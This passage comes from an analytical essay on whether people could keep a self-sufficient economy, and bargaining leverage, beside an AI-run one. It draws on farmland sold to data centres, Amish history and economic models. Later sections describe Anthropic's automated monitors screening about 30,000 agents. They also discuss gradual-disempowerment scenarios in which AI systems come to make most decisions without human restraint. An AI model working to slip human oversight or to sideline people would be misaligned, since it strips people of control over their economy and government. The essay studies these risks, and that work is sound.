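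The effect on particular farms is greater. Nearly one in five data centres operating in late 2026 stand on land that was farmed in 2008, according to *How AI data centers feed on farmland and the nation's agricultural crisis* (Graddy-Lovelace, Haque and Bradshaw, 2026). Some developers have offered farmers as much as $60,000 an acre. A farmer who owns his land can retire on such an offer, but a neighbour who rents that land or hoped to buy it loses the chance to farm it.

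The International Energy Agency reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that electricity demand from data centres rose by 17 percent that year, while total electricity demand rose by 3 percent. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the agency projects that data centres' consumption will roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or around 3 percent of the world's electricity.

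Exame's *A IA chegou ao campo* (2026) cites a US Department of Agriculture forecast that American farms will spend $8.5 billion on electricity in 2026, 48 percent more than in 2019. The increase reflects all causes, including inflation and greater use, so it does not show how much data centres contributed. The article also cites a Purdue University survey in which 68 percent of rural American respondents were very worried that new data centres would raise energy costs.

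Barnett's argument depends less on how much land data centres use now than on how long that use keeps growing. If data centres covered 215,000 acres in 2035 and that area doubled every five years, they would cover a tenth of American farmland after nine doublings, around 2080. Such growth is not guaranteed, since developers can put more computing on each acre and many communities are resisting new sites. The calculation suggests that people planning to live apart from an AI-run economy would have decades to secure land.

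### The Old Order Amish

The Old Order Amish are probably the closest existing example of people who keep their own economy beside a much richer one. They are a Christian group in North America who travel by horse and buggy and restrict the use of electricity, cars and tractors. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts their population at 421,200, and it doubles about every 20 years.

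The Amish are weaker evidence that a separate human-run economy can thrive than they first appear, because they have not been self-sufficient in recent times and depend on trade with outsiders more than they used to. Until the 1960s most of them lived on small family farms. In some communities fewer than 10 percent of households now get their main income from farming, according to the Young Center's *Occupations*. Others make furniture and sheds for sale, travel long distances to put up buildings for outsiders, or work in factories that outsiders own. Many Amish in northern Indiana assemble recreational vehicles for outsiders, since their own church does not allow them to drive the vehicles.

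The Amish who left farming did so largely because of the price of land. Ericksen, Ericksen and Hostetler (1980), in *The Cultivation of the Soil as a Moral Directive*, studied the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, who had large families and wanted a farm for each son. Industry, tourism and the growth of the Amish population were pushing up the price of land. Over the years the Amish had turned from subsistence farming to cash crops such as tobacco and tomatoes, because they needed money to buy farms from their non-Amish neighbours and go on living apart.

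Getting a farm became harder within a decade. Ericksen and colleagues interviewed couples in 1976. Of 36 men who had married in 1962, 29 owned farms and 4 rented them. Of 35 who had married in 1972, only 5 owned farms, while 15 rented and 15 had no farm of their own. The younger men had had less time to save, but they were also less likely to be running a farm within five years of marriage (57 percent, compared with 67 percent of the older group).

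Land has kept getting more expensive. The sociologist Donald Kraybill said in Marketplace's *Amish farmers become progressive to compete* (2012) that an Amish couple typically needed $2 million to set up a farm of 50 to 60 acres. A man named Lapp, who wants to found a more affordable settlement some distance away, told the public radio station CAI that only families with money would be able to keep farming in Lancaster County. The Amish founded 43 new settlements in the year to June 2026, and one common reason for starting a settlement is to find fertile land at a reasonable price.

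Ericksen and colleagues feared that the loss of farms would weaken the Amish church. In their survey, 98 percent of the grown children of men who still farmed had remained Amish, compared with 87 percent of the children of men who did not. This difference does not prove that farms kept people in the church, because families who cared less about Amish life may have been more willing to give up both. Later events suggest that the researchers were too pessimistic, since about 85 percent or more of young people still join the church even though most households in the largest settlements no longer farm.

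The Amish kept their community by giving up much of their self-sufficiency. That worked because outsiders wanted their furniture, barns and factory labour. In Restrepo's model, outsiders would pay no more for such work than the cost of the compute that could do it, and if land is scarce, those earnings might not cover the rent.

Some goods might hold their price because a person made them. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where spectators care about human effort, and find it hard to imagine compute replacing athletes. The Amish already benefit from something similar. In a dissertation on Amish businesswomen, Graybill found that many sell mainly to tourists, who come to Lancaster largely because the Amish live there. Such income could support a human-run sector as long as outsiders had money to spend and were interested in how its members lived.

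### Buying from outside

Members of a human-run sector would be tempted by cheap AI-made goods, but could buy them only if they had something to pay with. Suppose a settlement of 500 households has one shoemaker, who needs 400 customers to make a living, and AI-made shoes cost a tenth as much as his. As long as nobody in the settlement earns money outside it, he won't lose customers to the cheaper shoes, because nobody can pay for them.

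Now suppose the government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. If 101 households spend some of it on AI-made shoes, the shoemaker is left with 399 customers and closes his shop. The other households then have to buy shoes from outside too, and the baker loses a customer who paid in money from the settlement. A larger income could therefore break up such an economy faster than a smaller one, although its members might be better off.

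The Amish deal with temptation through the *Ordnung*, the rules of each church district, which restrict what members may own and use but do not generally forbid buying from outsiders. Members may shun someone who drives a car, refusing to eat with him until he confesses. Ericksen and colleagues doubted that shunning was what kept people in the community. About a third of the children who had left still saw their parents at least once a week, at least as often as Amish children of similar age who lived equally far away. Some had left before baptism and so had never faced shunning.

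The Amish population grows more because of high birth rates than because of strict rules. Amish families have about five children. If 85 percent of those children stay, each couple has just over four who remain Amish, and the population more than doubles in a generation. A human-run sector that kept the same share of its children but had two per family would shrink by 15 percent each generation, halving after about four. Larger families would prevent this decline, but all their children would need land.

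### Tools and suppliers

A sector that does without AI also needs somebody to make its tools. As American farmers bought tractors after 1940, horse-drawn equipment became hard to find. According to a blog post, *amish agricultural economics* (2011), Amish mechanics in Lancaster opened shops to repair old implements, and later bought tractor equipment and adapted it for horses. Ericksen and colleagues mention one such business, which also replaced rubber tyres with metal rims.

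This was an ingenious way to keep using an old technology, but it depended on outside factories continuing to make ploughs and mowers that a mechanic could convert. An AI-run economy might produce farm machines with no place for a driver and no parts that a village workshop could repair. The human-run sector would then need its own foundry, and would face the same problem of scale that the 100 households faced with the plough works. It could reduce the problem by choosing simpler tools, which would mean smaller harvests, or by buying steel from outside and making the rest itself.

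Medicine is harder to simplify. A settlement can train midwives and set broken bones, but it cannot make vaccines or insulin. It might stock up on tools for a decade, but insulin does not keep that long. If it buys these medicines from AI-run firms, it therefore needs outside income every year, much as the Tanzanian household needed money for salt and hoes.

If a government kept farmland in reserve in case people ever needed to live without AI, it would also have to pay some people to keep farming it by hand so that the skills weren't lost.

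### Who protects the land

The Amish can keep their farms because American courts and police protect their property. Their faith forbids violence, so they do not defend it themselves. When the government has pressed them, they have had little means to resist. In 1961 federal tax officials seized three workhorses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania who refused on religious grounds to pay Social Security tax. Four years later Congress exempted self-employed Amish from the tax, provided they also gave up its benefits.

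A human-run sector would depend on outsiders in the same way, and Restrepo assumes their restraint. In his model, everyone receives what their work and property are worth in a competitive market. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI companies could become rich enough to dominate politics and change how society shares out income. They could also rewrite planning laws or land taxes. A tax based on what a data-centre developer would pay for land could ruin a farmer who didn't want to sell.

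Voters can still protect land they care about. Opponents disrupted at least 45 data-centre projects in 27 American states in the second quarter of 2026, according to a report cited in CBS News' *Data centers are changing America's landscape, report says*. These campaigns work through local boards and state legislatures, which have to answer to nearby residents.

Leaving a human-run sector alone would also become more expensive as land rents rose. When land rents for 4 sacks an acre, outsiders who respect a family's claim to five acres give up 20 sacks a year in rent. At 18 sacks an acre they give up 90, and the higher rents go, the more reason they have to look for a way around the family's title.

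## Whether a human-run economy would give humans leverage

If a human-run sector kept its land and skills, its members would have a floor under their standard of living. They might also hope for leverage over the AI-run economy, because its owners would know that people could walk away. That hope depends on four premises:

1. People can withdraw from the AI-run economy and still live.
2. Whoever controls the AI-run economy would lose something that matters to them.
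3. Enough people would act together to cause that loss.
4. Those in control could not simply seize what people were withholding.

The Gold Coast cocoa farmers met all four conditions in 1937. They could eat, the merchant firms needed their cocoa, the chiefs discouraged anyone from selling early, and nobody sent soldiers to seize the beans. People facing an AI-run economy would be in a different position, mainly because its owners might not need anything people made.

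### Keeping the ability to leave

Rising rents, missing tools and a lack of medicine could make a human-run sector hard to sustain. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes another danger, which begins before AI systems can do everything. When people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it, and firms have less reason to train them. A student who thinks AI systems will design every water pump by the time she graduates will probably study something else. If most students do the same, a town that later wants to run its water supply without AI may find nobody who can.

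Shops could also stop stocking what such a town needs. If people's spending became a tiny part of the economy, firms might earn more by serving other firms than by making hand tools or seed for small farms. The ability to leave could then shrink without anyone intending it. Voters who are well supplied by the AI-run economy may also see little point in paying people to keep up the old skills.

### What a walkout would cost the owners

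Owners of capital currently need workers. A common formula for output is

Y = K^0.4 × L^0.6

where K is capital, such as buildings and machines, and L is labour. In a competitive market, workers then receive 60 percent of output and the owners of capital 40 percent. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers' share in the United States has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. If half the workers leave, output falls to 0.5^0.6, or about 66 percent, of its old level. The owners still receive 40 percent of it, so their income falls by about 34 percent.

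Restrepo expects this to change in the long run, when total output is the sum of what AI systems produce and what people produce. In the earlier example, 100 workers earned 2,000 of the 6,000 sacks of grain, and the owners of the compute received the other 4,000. If half the workers leave, output falls to 5,000 sacks. The lost 1,000 sacks are what the departing workers used to earn, so the owners still receive 4,000.

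| Share of workers who leave | Owners' income, when capital needs labour | Wage of each worker who stays, when capital needs labour | Compute owners' income, when output adds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −6% | +4% | No change |
| 50% | −34% | +32% | No change |
| 90% | −75% | +151% | No change |

Restrepo does not calculate the effect of a walkout, so the last column is an inference from his model. But he ends by making a similar point, that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, while in a world with AGI "we would not be missed." He was discussing whether work would still give people a sense of purpose, but the remark applies equally well to bargaining.

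The formula for today's economy probably understates the effect of a sudden walkout, because it assumes that the remaining workers can run all the machines. Cooks cannot replace the engineers who leave a power station, for example. Over several years, the formula may overstate the damage, since owners would have time to automate or invest in other countries.

People could keep some leverage in work that AI systems left to them. Suppose a cook earns 40 sacks a year and the compute to replace him would cost 60. If all the cooks refuse to work for less than 55 sacks, their customers may well pay. If they demand 65, machines will replace them. A strike could improve the cooks' pay, but it would not give them much say over larger decisions, such as how many data centres to build.

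Researchers would have more bargaining power, because the technology they improve raises the output of every unit of compute. But in Restrepo's extended model, AI systems eventually do all the essential scientific work too. The loss from human scientists leaving would then be very small, though not zero.

This end point may be a long way off. Until AI systems can do every essential task, the people who can do the remaining ones may be in a very strong bargaining position. Restrepo expects them to earn large but temporary premiums. Some workers' leverage could therefore peak shortly before they lose it.

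### Governments that do not need their people

Governments have also needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need has protected citizens at least as much as voting has. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in 2025, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." A government that wants a productive workforce has a reason to build schools even if nobody can vote it out, and a ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to consider whether they will obey. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and machines do most of the policing, governments lose these reasons to treat people well.

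In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare such governments to those funded by oil. In their view, powerful organisations look after people because they bring in money or could threaten the organisation's hold on power. Silicon Valley companies, for example, gave their engineers free meals and did their laundry because good engineers were hard to replace. A government with plenty of oil money has less reason to educate its citizens, since it does not need to tax their earnings.

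One suggested indicator is where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of it in the average rich country in 2022. Oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to provide shares like these, governments would depend much less on people's work.

But oil states have differed widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and had each lived under one autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers share oil wealth when they fear losing power without popular support. If they are right,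 people can have leverage over a government that does not need their labour, provided they can threaten its hold on power.

Drago and Laine doubt that this would work against a government with advanced AI. Such a government would still have no economic reason to invest in its people, and it could take back its concessions once the danger had passed. AI surveillance and armed drones might also let it detect and defeat a revolt early. The last objection seems the strongest, because Oman's rulers had to rely on human soldiers and informers.

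Norway is a more hopeful case. It was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Voters can apparently still constrain a government that gets a lot of money from elsewhere. But Norway still collects most of its revenue from sources other than oil, so its case doesn't show what happens when a government hardly needs its people's work.

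### How far AI firms still depend on people

The best recent figures on this come from an index published in September 2026 by Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. The index measures how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which Epoch AI devised. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 no person takes part.

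In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5. On these figures, people still directed or supervised everything the index covered, but their role was shrinking fast.

The method has obvious limits. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff and AI systems carried out each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude assigned the levels. Anthropic was therefore using its own product to assess that product, and it has a reason to overstate what Claude can do because it sells Claude. Its chief executive has also called for slower AI development, and evidence of fast automation helps him make that case. The records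 may also omit decisions that people made in conversation and never wrote down.

A group's share of the work is also a poor measure of its leverage, because a small task can hold up everything else. By June 2026, human review of code had become the main constraint inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Suppose a program used to take ten days to write and two to check, and AI cuts the writing to one day. Checking then takes two days out of three instead of two out of twelve. If the reviewers walk out, the company has to stop releasing code or release it unchecked.

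The company may depend heavily on human reviewers, but only on a few of them. About 30,000 AI agents were at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Automated monitors screened all their actions, and Mint reports that a further system passed only about 50 of the most serious cases a week to people, which a small team could handle.

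Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or compute. They calculated that this would require each one-point rise in a general index of AI capability to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9 percent since coding agents appeared. This suggests that AI progress cannot yet sustain its own acceleration, though they think the effect has been getting stronger.

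Their estimate rests partly on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and such reports are unreliable. METR, which evaluates AI systems and employs Cunningham, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that well-calibrated answers are hard to get from surveys of this kind.

The 15 percent threshold concerns whether progress could speed up with the same number of researchers, so it does not predict what would happen if they left. A company could pass it and still need every researcher it had. Cunningham and colleagues define "automatability" as AI matching human researchers' improvements at the same cost, which is closer to a test of whether a company could withstand a strike. They list human labour as a possible bottleneck if AI agents can help with only some parts of research, for instance because they lack good judgement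 about what to try.

AI firms also need people outside their laboratories, including those who make chips, build data centres and run power stations. A strike in any of these trades could do serious damage in 2026. But few of these specialists could feed themselves from their own land. A family that lived by growing maize would be much safer in a long dispute, but withdrawing its labour would not stop any data centre.

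### Land, electricity, votes and spending

People may still control other things that an AI-run economy needs. Drago and Laine expect landlords and energy companies to earn more than ever, because AI systems will need sites and power even if they need no workers. Restrepo's result about a walkout also changes if the people who leave take scarce land with them. Being able to live without AI could then make it safer for people to withhold these things.

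Suppose a town owns a dam that powers a data centre. In a dispute, the town can cut off the electricity, and the data centre's owner can cut off the AI-run deliveries, payments and medical services that the town uses. If they split the gain from settling equally, as in Nash's solution, the owner's yearly payment for the electricity is half the amount by which its loss in the dispute would exceed the town's.

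| | Town relies on AI and would lose 60 sacks | Town can manage without AI and would lose 10 sacks |
|---|---|---|
| Owner has no other power and would lose 100 sacks | Owner pays 20 | Owner pays 45 |
| Owner has other power and would lose 20 sacks | Town pays 20 | Owner pays 5 |

When the owner badly needs the town's electricity, the town can charge more than twice as much for it if it can manage without AI. A town that could live entirely without AI but had no dam would neither receive nor pay anything. In this example, self-sufficiency protects the town from retaliation, while the dam gives the owner a reason to make an offer.

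Land works in much the same way, but developers can often build elsewhere, and a family that sells its farm gives up its leverage for a single payment. A lease would let the family keep some control of the site. However, a family cannot lease out the field it relies on for food, so a sector that needed all its land for food could block developers but would have little to offer them.

People who can support themselves can also vote with less fear of punishment. After the British general election of 1868, some Welsh landlords evicted tenants who had voted against their wishes. Parliament introduced the secret ballot four years later, but a government could still threaten a whole group of voters with a cut in the payments they live on. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this for people who lose their jobs to AI, because a government that taxes AI companies and supports everyone else gains economic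 leverage over its citizens. People with their own food and fuel could oppose the government at less risk.

The political philosopher Karl Widerquist made a general case for this kind of independence in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013). He held that people are free only if they have the power to say no, meaning they can refuse to work for others and still live decently. People without property lack this power because others own the resources they would need to support themselves. He favoured giving everyone an unconditional income large enough to let them refuse.

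Widerquist mainly wanted to protect people from being forced to serve others. His argument supports a floor, which would matter even if nobody wanted people's services. It supports leverage only where employers need workers and have to improve their offers when people refuse. A basic income also leaves people dependent on the government that pays it, whereas a farm continues to produce food if the payments stop. But many people who could never run a farm could live on a basic income.

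Companies also need legal consent, such as building permits and shareholder approval. Legislators can strengthen this requirement by making a human official approve important decisions about AI. But an official who relies on an AI system for all his advice may approve whatever it recommends. People who had kept up the relevant skills without AI could give him a second opinion, which is one way a small human-run sector might be useful to everyone else.

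Consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of the American economy, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so a large boycott could still hurt, though much less if wages fell and firms traded mostly with one another. Members of a human-run sector would have little spending to withhold, because they would already buy almost nothing from AI-run firms. Regular customers who could manage without those firms would be better placed to threaten a boycott.

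### Acting together

Peasants found it hard to organise, and workers leaving an AI-run economy would have similar problems. When capital needs labour, a walkout by half the workforce would raise the wages of those who stayed by about a third, so each worker would do best by staying while others left. In Restrepo's long-run economy, those who stayed would get no such raise, but the walkout would give workers no leverage because the owners would lose nothing.

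The number of people who must cooperate depends on what they are withholding. One town council can close a dam, but changing national policy takes millions of voters, and a company that faces strict rules in one country may move to another. Drago and Laine fear that a government that taxed AI companies to pay its citizens an income would fall behind governments that did not.

People without jobs would have plenty of time to organise, but Duvenaud thinks this could backfire. Governments can tolerate protests now because most people have to go to work, but they might restrict civil liberties if a third of the population could block roads all day. Wiblin pointed out the apparent tension in saying that people would lose political power because they had become such effective activists. Duvenaud agreed that this was his view and added that governments would no longer need to let people move about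 freely for the sake of the economy.

Duvenaud also expects people who live on government payments to compete with one another. If the total is fixed, more for one group means less for another, so each group has a reason to argue that its way of life deserves support. He accepts that people might instead join forces to demand a larger total. People in a human-run sector who asked for protected farmland could face this competition early, since families who wanted cheaper housing might want the same land.

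### Taking what people withhold

A threat to withhold something fails if the other side can take it. Land and power stations are fairly easy to seize, because a new owner can run them with other workers or machines. Skilled work is much harder to obtain by force, as Tanzanian officials discovered when villagers neglected the communal fields. This would weaken people's bargaining position in an AI-run economy, because its owners would want land and energy but have little use for reluctant workers.

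Duvenaud described to Wiblin how a seizure might happen. A family or small commune withdraws from the economy and lives happily on an acre. As resources become scarce, others come to see this as "criminally decadent", because the same land and energy could support millions of digital beings. Pressure grows to put the acre to better use. Duvenaud called this one of the vaguer parts of his argument. He thought that property rights might survive and that keeping humans alive could take very few resources. He also expected people to live well for a long time before any such shortage.

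Owners of AI companies would have some reason not to take the family's acre, because the same laws protect the land under their data centres, and a government that ignored one title might later ignore others. But a legislature can allow compulsory purchase of farms without endangering data centres. And if AI systems came to make most decisions themselves, as Kulveit and colleagues think possible, people could not count on the habits and loyalties that have sometimes restrained human rulers.

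A human-run sector might also attract attention by being useful to the government's opponents. In Malaya, the authorities moved farmers into fenced villages because their food was reaching rebels. Settlements that could feed striking workers or protesters for months would help them hold out longer, which would give a hostile government a reason to shut the settlements down.

### Leaving and being heard

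Much of a human-run sector's protection would come from laws, so its members would need political influence even if they wanted nothing else from the outside world. Separation could reduce that influence. Suppose 52 of every 100 voters want to limit new data centres. If 10 of those 52 move to a settlement without AI and stop voting, the limit loses 48 to 42. The people most willing to leave would probably be among those who cared most about the issue, as Hirschman observed of customers who abandoned the Nigerian railways.

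They could still vote, and if they settled close together, they might even elect their own representatives. But over time they would know less about how AI companies worked and have fewer friends inside them. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reports that an Anthropic researcher started much of the public debate about AI safety in September 2026 when he resigned and warned of AI's dangers. The company could presumably manage without his labour, but people listened because he had worked there. Somebody who had spent twenty years on a farm without AI would have found it harder to be heard.

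A country could try to avoid this by keeping most people in the main economy and helping them maintain a fallback, such as local food reserves, clinics that can run without AI and regular practice in using them. People could then still apply pressure through their jobs, customers and colleagues, and if a dispute cut off AI services, they could hold out for months, though not for generations. Maintaining the fallback would cost money every year.

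People who withdraw completely may find it easier to win an exemption for themselves, as the Amish did from Social Security tax, than to change policy for everyone. A government might similarly guarantee some farmland to people who reject AI and otherwise let the AI-run economy develop as before.
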